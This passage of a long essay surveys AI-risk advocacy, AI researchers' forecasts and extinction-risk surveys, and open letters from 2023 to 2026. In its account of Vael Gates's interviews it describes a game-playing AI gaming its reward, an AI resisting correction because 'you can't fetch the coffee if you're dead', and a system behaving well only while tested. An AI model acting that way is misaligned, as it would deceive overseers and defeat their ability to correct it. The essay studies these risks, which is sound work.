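The institute tried to win over AI researchers first. According to Alexander, this seemed necessary because when physicists and businessmen warned about AI, journalists replied that real experts weren't worried, and quoted Ng or LeCun. Warnings to the public were unlikely to persuade many people while journalists could still give that reply. The work itself also required people who understood AI, and they were more likely to join in if nobody had just accused their field of endangering humanity.

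The strategy worked quite well on its own terms. Russell had found that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern were privately taking the issue seriously, and the letter gave them something respectable to sign. It also gave Musk a reason to pay for research. Selman had reported in 2009 that scientists were comfortable, but in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) he told The New York Times that researchers were building very powerful systems and "we cannot understand their impact".

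The drawback was that newspaper readers couldn't tell from the signatures on the 2015 letter how worried anyone was, since someone who thought AI might kill everyone and someone who wanted fewer software bugs could both sign it. The letter fell short on candor, even if every sentence in it was true.

The public also had no say. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that invitation-only meetings let the people who build a technology decide which questions count. The 1975 meeting at least included a handful of journalists. Many of its organizers attended a workshop 25 years later, where participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, partly because scientists now had large commercial interests. Blue and Hogan go too far in claiming that much of the 2017 program dealt with ways around regulation. The published schedule includes the question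 of how to update laws and treaties, and speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union took part. But Blue and Hogan's main point, which matches the argument from consent, is right, because nobody at Asilomar represented the people who would have to live with the results. Some specialists also felt shut out. Bill Hibbard wrote in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that he had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar, where he would have pressed for openness about what advanced AI systems are for.

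### The skeptics

Ng compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the technology writer Jaron Lanier said in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that the argument was really about religion. Alexander observed that in 2015 both sides thought human-level AI was far off and banning AI research would be foolish. They disagreed about whether to start safety research before anyone knew what the dangerous systems would look like.

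Russell answered that Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, he said, so the situation was more like moving humanity to Mars without planning what anyone would breathe. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to catch any serious danger. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, which was what Pinker wanted them to stop doing. His reply seems logically sound to me, though it doesn't settle how early people should start raising concerns.

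AI100 went further than Ng. Its first report, in 2016, said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell had never before seen serious AI researchers say in public that their field's long-term goal was out of reach. He likened it to leading cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument, and he couldn't see what evidence would show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform a human brain. "Probably" impossible is a strong claim to make without a reason, though the sentence could be defended as a remark about film robots. The claim also closely matches the 2009 advice to reassure outsiders, which is some reason to distrust it.

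### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Some critics think the warnings made the danger worse. On this view, a rich or ambitious person who hears that superhuman AI could decide humanity's future concludes that such AI is possible and that whoever builds it first will matter enormously. If they distrust the current leader, they start a rival, and each new rival gives the others a reason to hurry.

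Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it. At the 2026 trial, he testified that he had argued with Page in 2015 about whether AI was dangerous, and that Page had accused him of favoring humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury, according to Fortune (2026). He put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)), nearly four times what he gave for safety research after the Puerto Rico meeting. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Altman, testifying for the defense, also called Musk a "critical contributor". An email among the trial exhibits showed that Musk had lost confidence that OpenAI could compete with Google and DeepMind (The Verge, 2026). He now runs xAI, which competes with all three.

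Musk had a motive to tell the story this way, because his case was that OpenAI had betrayed a protective mission. OpenAI's lawyer said he had simply lost a power struggle. The quarrel Musk described was also private. He and Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, both attended the Puerto Rico conference eleven months before OpenAI launched, but that doesn't show that they planned anything there. There is good evidence that fear of AI helped create OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that the conferences did.

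The usual reply is that progress would have come anyway. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, far more than Musk contributed. A warning published in the NZ Herald that year already described "an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments", and Selman's slides listed Google, Facebook and Baidu as investing on a scale new to the field. But DeepMind only partly supports this reply, because people who took superhuman AI seriously were building it on both sides of the rivalry. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written in his dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of joining Google.

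So the reply is a good argument against the claim that warnings caused modern AI, but a weaker one against the claim that they added a major competitor and made the race happen sooner. Nobody can say how much sooner. Staying silent in 2015 would not have stopped Google, and would probably have left safety research with less money.

### The principles in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are voluntary, and nobody specified what would count as breaking one. Companies have followed some that were easy to follow. One is to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on AI, which is easy for executives who expect AGI soon. Another is to accompany investment in AI with safety research. The frontier companies do fund such research, but the principle doesn't set a minimum.

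The principles on cooperation have fared worst. They call for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among developers, and for teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Musk and Altman, both guests at Asilomar, ended up in court against each other. The near-simultaneous releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026 are hard to call active cooperation, though they don't prove that anyone cut corners. In its 2023 letter calling for a pause, the institute complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care described in the principles.

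Other cases are harder to judge. Under the principles, superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning a similar mission, but the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether he was right. Systems designed to improve themselves recursively must also be "subject to strict safety and control measures". OpenAI has said that GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself, but the principles don't define "strict", so they give no standard for judging its controls.

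The principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons depends mostly on governments. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark, who helped organize both of the institute's meetings, no longer relies on voluntary commitments. In February 2026 he said people's safety and rights should not depend on any company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law.

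## Surveys of AI researchers and interviews with them

The guesses about human-level AI at Puerto Rico came from people who had chosen to spend a weekend on the subject. A survey can do better by starting from a list, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and counting how many reply. Claims such as "AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction" usually come from surveys like this. Whether such a claim is fair depends a good deal on who answered and how the question was worded.

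### The first polls

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes some early surveys. In 1973 the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said never, and the same share said in more than 50 years.

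Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be an even chance that machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and how likely it was that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Even chance by (median) | Chance of catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
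| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Attendees of the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted, were the most likely to reply, expected human-level AI soonest and were the most worried. Because they supplied 72 of the 170 answers, they pulled the overall figure for catastrophe up to 18 percent, more than double the figure from the most cited authors. They had selected themselves twice, first by attending a conference on AGI and then by answering the email.

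The overall date also depended on the kind of average. The median was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean by decades. Müller and Bostrom excluded seven answers of "never" from both figures.

### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of these surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, for which the group wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of these, 352 (21 percent) answered. In 2022 the group got 738 answers (a 17 percent response rate). For the 2023 round it added four more venues and wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied.

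Sampling from these lists is clearly better than surveying conference guests, because publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't imply any interest in superhuman AI. Grace and colleagues also tried to limit bias in who responded. Their emails described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people who were worried or dismissive would have little more reason to reply than others. They offered $50 to a small group, found that it raised the response rate, and then offered it to everyone. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so advocates did not dominate the survey.

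Some groups replied less than others. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents and found that people in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented. Neither difference seems to have affected the results much, since academics and industry researchers gave the same median for extinction risk, and senior researchers answered much like junior ones. But a comparison like this can only use public information, such as employer and citations, so it can't show whether nonrespondents were less worried than respondents.

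To get a date, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through the three points, which gives the probability, according to respondent $i$, that AI will reach the milestone within $t$ years. Then they averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

The published date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches one half, which may not be a date that any respondent would choose. If half the respondents gave an 80 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and the other half gave 20 percent, the average would be 50 percent, and the headline would be that researchers expect it in 2040.

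### All tasks or all jobs

The surveys asked some respondents when machines would surpass people at all tasks, and others when machines would surpass people in all occupations. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone used the machines.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
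| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are hard to reconcile. An accountant's job consists of tasks such as checking invoices, preparing tax returns and explaining them to clients. If machines can do each of these better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or only a little later. In 2023 the forecast wait was 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. Mostly different people answered the two questions (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations), but they were assigned at random, so the gap must come mainly from the difference between the questions.

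Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave a later date when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks began by asking people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may well have made them think of difficulties that are easy to miss when the question is about "every task", in which case the later date reflects more thought. But they may also have failed to imagine a machine doing any job they could picture a person doing, and the survey results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

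A smaller change of wording also changed the forecast date. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could do all tasks. The rest gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve either way. In 2023, the first version produced an even chance by 2040 and the second by 2057. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the published estimate of 2047 combines them with equal weight.

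These effects make any single date from the surveys weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. They affect comparisons between years much less, as long as the wording stays the same. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022, so researchers did come to expect human-level AI sooner between the two surveys. Expectations had not shifted this way before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which the even-chance date was 2060, about the same as in 2016. It also resurveyed some people from the 2016 survey, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could easily have been chance.

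Researchers' opinions about what follows human-level AI have hardly changed. In all three rounds the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them. The median chance of this happening within 30 years was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the later rounds. Grace and colleagues also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. People who publish on AI thus commonly consider Good's idea possible, though most of them do not expect it to happen.

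### The chance of extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or comparable disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent.

Ten invented answers with roughly the same spread show how both can be right: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 75 percent. The middle two are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The sum is 163, so the mean is 16.3 percent. The last two answers make up almost three quarters of that sum. If both were 100 percent instead, the median would stay at 5 percent and the mean would rise to 24.3 percent.

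The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, so it is misleading to say that "the average AI researcher sees a 16 percent chance of extinction," even though 16 percent is the correct mean. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right, and had no other information, should adopt the mean, because it gives the most worried respondents the same weight as the rest. However, some high answers may not be real estimates, since people sometimes write 50 percent when they mean that they have no idea. Giving either number alone also leaves out the enormous disagreement among researchers. It would be more informative to say that the median answer was 5 percent and that 47 percent of those asked said 10 percent or more.

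The wording also affected these answers. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 people about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in general. But the median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent, both higher than for the general question. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. A third group answered the general question for the next 100 years only, and gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. When respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", the mean for the worst one was only 9 percent.

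The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If none of the 85 percent who didn't reply would have given a 10 percent chance or more, the true share of researchers who would is about 7 percent. If all of them would have, it is about 92 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that nonrespondents resemble respondents. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers that Grace and colleagues cite, 36 percent of 327 respondents found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 percent of the people in that field took part, so this survey has the same weakness. Still, several surveys with different organizers and questions have found a large minority who take such outcomes seriously, which makes it hard to argue that only a fringe worries about them.

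In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, although about half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. False information was the most common concern among the eleven scenarios they rated, with 86 percent substantially or extremely concerned about it. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 35 percent chose slower progress and 38 percent chose faster progress. The clearest change since 2016 is in the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority, which rose from 49 to 70 percent. Nearly all of that increase came before ChatGPT was released.

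### Forecasts and what happened

The usual objection to these forecasts is that experts predict badly. Grace and colleagues raised it themselves in 2017, citing a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. They replied that research and development often advances quite steadily over long periods even when single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that the average of many guesses tends to be more accurate than a typical guess. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the survey's 32 milestones within ten years, a period that has now ended, and Grace and colleagues pointed out that the forecasts could therefore be checked against what happened.

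Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 round, those forecast to take AI the longest were in research. About 250 researchers estimated when AI would be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing so within 27 years, or by about 2050. The forecasts gave an even chance within 22 years for routinely proving theorems fit for the top journals, and within 19 years for carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up for a leading conference.

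The forecast of an even chance by 2042 that AI could do machine-learning research already looks late. Three years into that 19-year wait, agents in the 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues beat specialists' published models within twelve hours. That is a large part of the work, though it falls short of designing a study and writing the paper. The result can't refute the forecast, because an even chance by that date leaves some chance of success much earlier. AI had already progressed quickly in mathematics by 2024. Grace and colleagues note that the AI Index, an annual report on the field, had AI trailing people at competition problems in April of that year. Three months later, the program AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

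Experts have also sometimes expected progress too soon. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and the later surveys, the newer respondents gave later dates for 15, which suggests that the 2016 group had been too optimistic about many of them. The newer respondents also gave later dates for automating truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, but an earlier date for automating AI researchers. The first three jobs involve a good deal of physical work and the last involves almost none. It is plausible that researchers overestimated robots and underestimated machines that work with text and symbols, though four occupations aren't enough to establish this.

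Another version of the objection is that human-level AI is always predicted to be about 25 years away, as Müller and Bostrom noted of earlier predictions. Their own survey and the 2023 survey fit that pattern, but the expected wait was 45 years in 2016 and about 37 in 2022. The predicted year stayed close to 2060 from 2016 to 2022, so the wait got shorter, as it should if the forecasters were sincere.

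Karger and colleagues compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. In 2022 the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The superforecasters have the better record, but it comes from questions that were settled within months or a few years, and their accuracy may not carry over to something that has never happened.

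People who specialize in forecasting have expected human-level AI at least as soon as AI researchers have. Grace and colleagues compare their survey's forecast of 2047 with two others from 2023: 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, and 2039 from the forecasting platform Metaculus. By 2025 the Metaculus date had moved to 2031. The forecasts don't use identical definitions, so a difference of a few years means little.

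Expert forecasts are still useful. They are poor evidence for a particular date, but better evidence that researchers disagree, both about whether disaster is imminent and about whether there is anything to worry about. A planner could reasonably use them to decide which possibilities to prepare for. Few governments would ignore a 10 percent chance of a war, and the 2023 respondents gave the same chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2027.

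### Why experts disagree

Surveys like these measure how much researchers disagree but don't explain why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind researchers' estimates. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. An "expert" could be someone with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience. About two thirds of respondents were academics, and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the study.

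Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. LeCun and Russell also disagree about whether AI will develop such drives, and this seems to be the main crux, because someone who expects AI to remain a tool has no reason to worry that it will resist being switched off.

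The clusters overlap more than they might seem to. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is coherent, but people overlook this position when they sort each other into "doomers" and "accelerationists".

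Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gain resources. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew such ideas tended to be more worried. For example, 15 percent of the people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

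Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is thin. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

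Field ran a better test by giving people the arguments and seeing whether they changed their minds. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four short readings: Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. Field interprets this as a sign that participants' worldviews are robust. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also unlikely to change beliefs formed over a career.

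### Vael Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them at random from those with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and five on outside recommendation, invited them by cold email, and paid them. The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates loosely followed a script, asking what the researchers thought of AI's future, presenting two arguments for worrying about it, and discussing their objections.

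Gates (2022) set out the arguments in a talk at Stanford that June. The first is the alignment problem. Developers have to express what they want as something a machine can measure and maximize, and they often leave something out. In one experiment, developers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The AI found a corner where the boat could circle forever collecting bonuses, and it never finished the race. Human values are much harder to write down than the rules of a race, and they differ between people and change over time. The problem should therefore get worse as systems take on a wider range of tasks.

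Developers normally deal with such failures by trial and error. The second argument, which relies on instrumental convergence, is meant to show why that might stop working. Russell's example is a robot sent to get coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the goal is slightly wrong, the system has a reason to stop people from correcting it. So the developers of a sufficiently capable system may have only one chance to get its goal right.

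At some point in their interviews, 75 percent of the interviewees said they expected AGI eventually. Of these, 32 percent thought it would come within 50 years, 40 percent said 50 to 200 years, and 18 percent said later still. Many were very unsure, and some gave more than one answer. Another 22 percent of all interviewees thought AGI would never happen, most often because they couldn't see how current methods would lead there. Interviewees were divided on both arguments, with substantial numbers on each side.

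Some objected that researchers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch problems before release. Both are reasonable expectations for ordinary software, but they answer the second argument only if a system behaves the same way during tests as it does afterward. A system with a reason to avoid correction would also have a reason to behave well while people are testing it. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and society survives them. That is partly because a dishonest employee, unlike an AI system, can't make many copies of himself.

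A better objection was that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. The talk repeatedly describes systems "perfectly aligned" with human values, a standard that nothing ever built has met. The concern still applies without the word "perfectly" if a small error in the goal would be enough to make a system resist correction. Researchers don't yet know whether it would, but they can partly settle the question by experiment. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned that people would misuse AI than that AI would pursue the wrong goals.

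Although 76 percent had heard of AI safety, only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 showed some interest. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who weren't interested said it wasn't their problem, or that they would want to see examples of alignment failures in current systems.

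When Gates's team followed up five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. Those percentages are high for a conversation of an hour or less, especially compared with the tiny shifts after Field's readings. But people were reporting to the project that had paid and interviewed them, and politeness alone would push the numbers up. There was also no comparison group, and some of those interviewed might have changed their minds without talking to Gates, because several striking models came out that April and May. These included DALL-E 2 and Gato, a system that could play video games, write captions for images and control a robot arm. The 51 percent could also include people who came away more confident that the arguments are wrong.

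In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warns against treating researchers as a crowd of impressionable young people, because those with established careers have worked-out views. Changing their minds takes a real dialogue fitted to the individual, and the relationship between the two people matters as well as the argument. Field reports that Gates found machine-learning researchers prefer more technical, less philosophical texts by other machine-learning researchers. Field's participants likewise found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four readings. Russell coauthored a textbook that many of them would have known as students.

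## Open letters and public statements, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a survey, which counts opinions without showing who holds them, an open letter shows that particular researchers, such as Bengio or Russell, want something done. It doesn't show what the thousands of researchers who didn't sign think. Between 2023 and 2026, two American nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, published four texts on advanced AI that drew wide support. The texts differ greatly in how much action they call for.

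### What the four texts ask for

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that labs followed them. The signers also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on AI-generated material and tracking of the largest computing facilities. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several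 nonprofits. The other signers first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. They don't say how large the risk is or what anyone should do about it. The center wanted to make the worst risks easier to discuss, and to create "common knowledge" that many experts take them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it. Professors who kept their worries private because they expected colleagues to laugh would no longer have that reason once they saw those colleagues' names on the list.

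The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". None of the earlier texts required public agreement, although the argument from consent depends on it.

The longest text is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition ratified in New Orleans in January and released on March 4. Some of its 33 principles are broad ("Humanity must remain in control"), while others are nearly specific enough to be legislation. For example, executives would face criminal penalties for systems that cause catastrophic harm, and companies would have to test before release whether their chatbots make users more suicidal. One principle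 repeats the 2025 prohibition nearly word for word.

| Text | Main demand | What it leaves open | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | How to measure power and check compliance | 31,810 people |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Every policy question | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
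| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until two conditions hold | Who decides that they hold | 134,015 people |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles | Which principles a given signer accepts | About 40 organizations and more than 100 individuals |

### Breadth against precision

People usually sign a text only if they accept all of it, so every extra demand gives somebody a reason to refuse. Suppose 90 percent of the people asked would accept any given demand, and objections to different demands are unrelated. Then 90 percent would sign a text with one demand, about 35 percent would sign one with ten, and about 3 percent would sign one with 33. Real objections overlap, so fewer people would refuse than this suggests, but a long list of firm demands will still be hard to sign.

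The declaration has signers agree only "with the spirit" of its principles, so a teachers' union and a conservative think tank can both endorse it while each dislikes several of them. But this also means that nobody can hold either signer to any particular principle.

The signatures of the frontier companies' heads are the best evidence for the trade-off. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement left them free to start larger training runs, which the pause letter would have stopped. The letter's early signers included a few people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft but none from OpenAI, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*.

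The signature totals fit the trade-off less well. The 2025 superintelligence statement has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, even though a ban with no end date is a stronger demand than a six-month pause. Totals also depend on who promotes a text, for how long, and whether anyone checks the signatures. The Future of Life Institute counted 15,000 names on the superintelligence statement on its first day. When the total later stood at 71,390, about 5,000 of those came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The pause letter leaked before the institute was ready, and pranksters added people who had never signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each of its signers by email or in person. The signers' identities are therefore better evidence than the totals.

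The 2025 statement and its press release define superintelligence differently. The signing page describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at 60 percent of cognitive tasks but did badly at the rest would be prohibited only under the press release's definition.

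Signers disagree about whether they asked for a ban. Russell says in the press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are defensible, because how long the prohibition lasts depends on how hard its conditions are to meet. If "broad scientific consensus" meant the 90 percent that the institute required at Asilomar, a small minority of researchers could keep the prohibition in force for decades, whereas a government that required only a bare majority might lift it within a few years.

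### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers of the pause letter what they had meant by signing (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer at MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form.

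Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't believe that anybody who signed expected one. Elon Musk, the most famous signer, told a conference in Paris in June 2023 that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause but wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one (Fortune, 2023). Several signers also disagreed with the letter itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read all of it.

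Most of the people interviewed wanted to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since an executive who wanted to slow down could point to it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was aiming at regulators because he thought that regulation, unlike a thousand signatures, would change something. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, wanted to reach the public. He said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

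Most of those interviewed worried less about extinction than about false information, lost jobs, weapons, fraud with cloned voices, and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. The group agreed that development was going too fast.

This was a class project with a tiny sample. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample was biased, since people with reservations may have been keener than others to explain themselves. The paper also gives no count of how many people had each motive, so it can't show which was most common. It is still good evidence that a signature on the letter could mean very different things, because a few clear cases are enough to show this.

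Signing a letter despite disagreeing with parts of it also raises a problem of candor. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, defended the practice on the grounds that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so you sign if the overall sentiment matches yours. People choose a political party in the same way. But journalists and ministers treated the signatures as expert support for a pause, whereas nobody treats a vote as expert testimony on each line of a party's program. Someone who disagreed with almost every line could have published a paragraph of their own, or signed with a note. The institute openly acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signers agreed with the letter completely, but far fewer people will have read the FAQ than the headlines.

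### Why some people reject a single sentence

The demand in the one-sentence statement is so modest that people's reasons for disagreeing with it are interesting. Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveys opinion on AI, found that 59 percent of American adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the group recruited another 1,101 Americans online, asked for their reasons, and sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into categories. An answer could fall into more than one category.

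The most common objection, in 36 percent of the answers, was that other things matter more. Many of these people were reacting to the comparison in the sentence, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Climate change also came up often. Another 23 percent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent that it was not yet a threat. One of these had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and pointed out that 39 years had gone by. About 9 percent thought that people would always control AI, often because they believed it does only what someone has programmed it to do. Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

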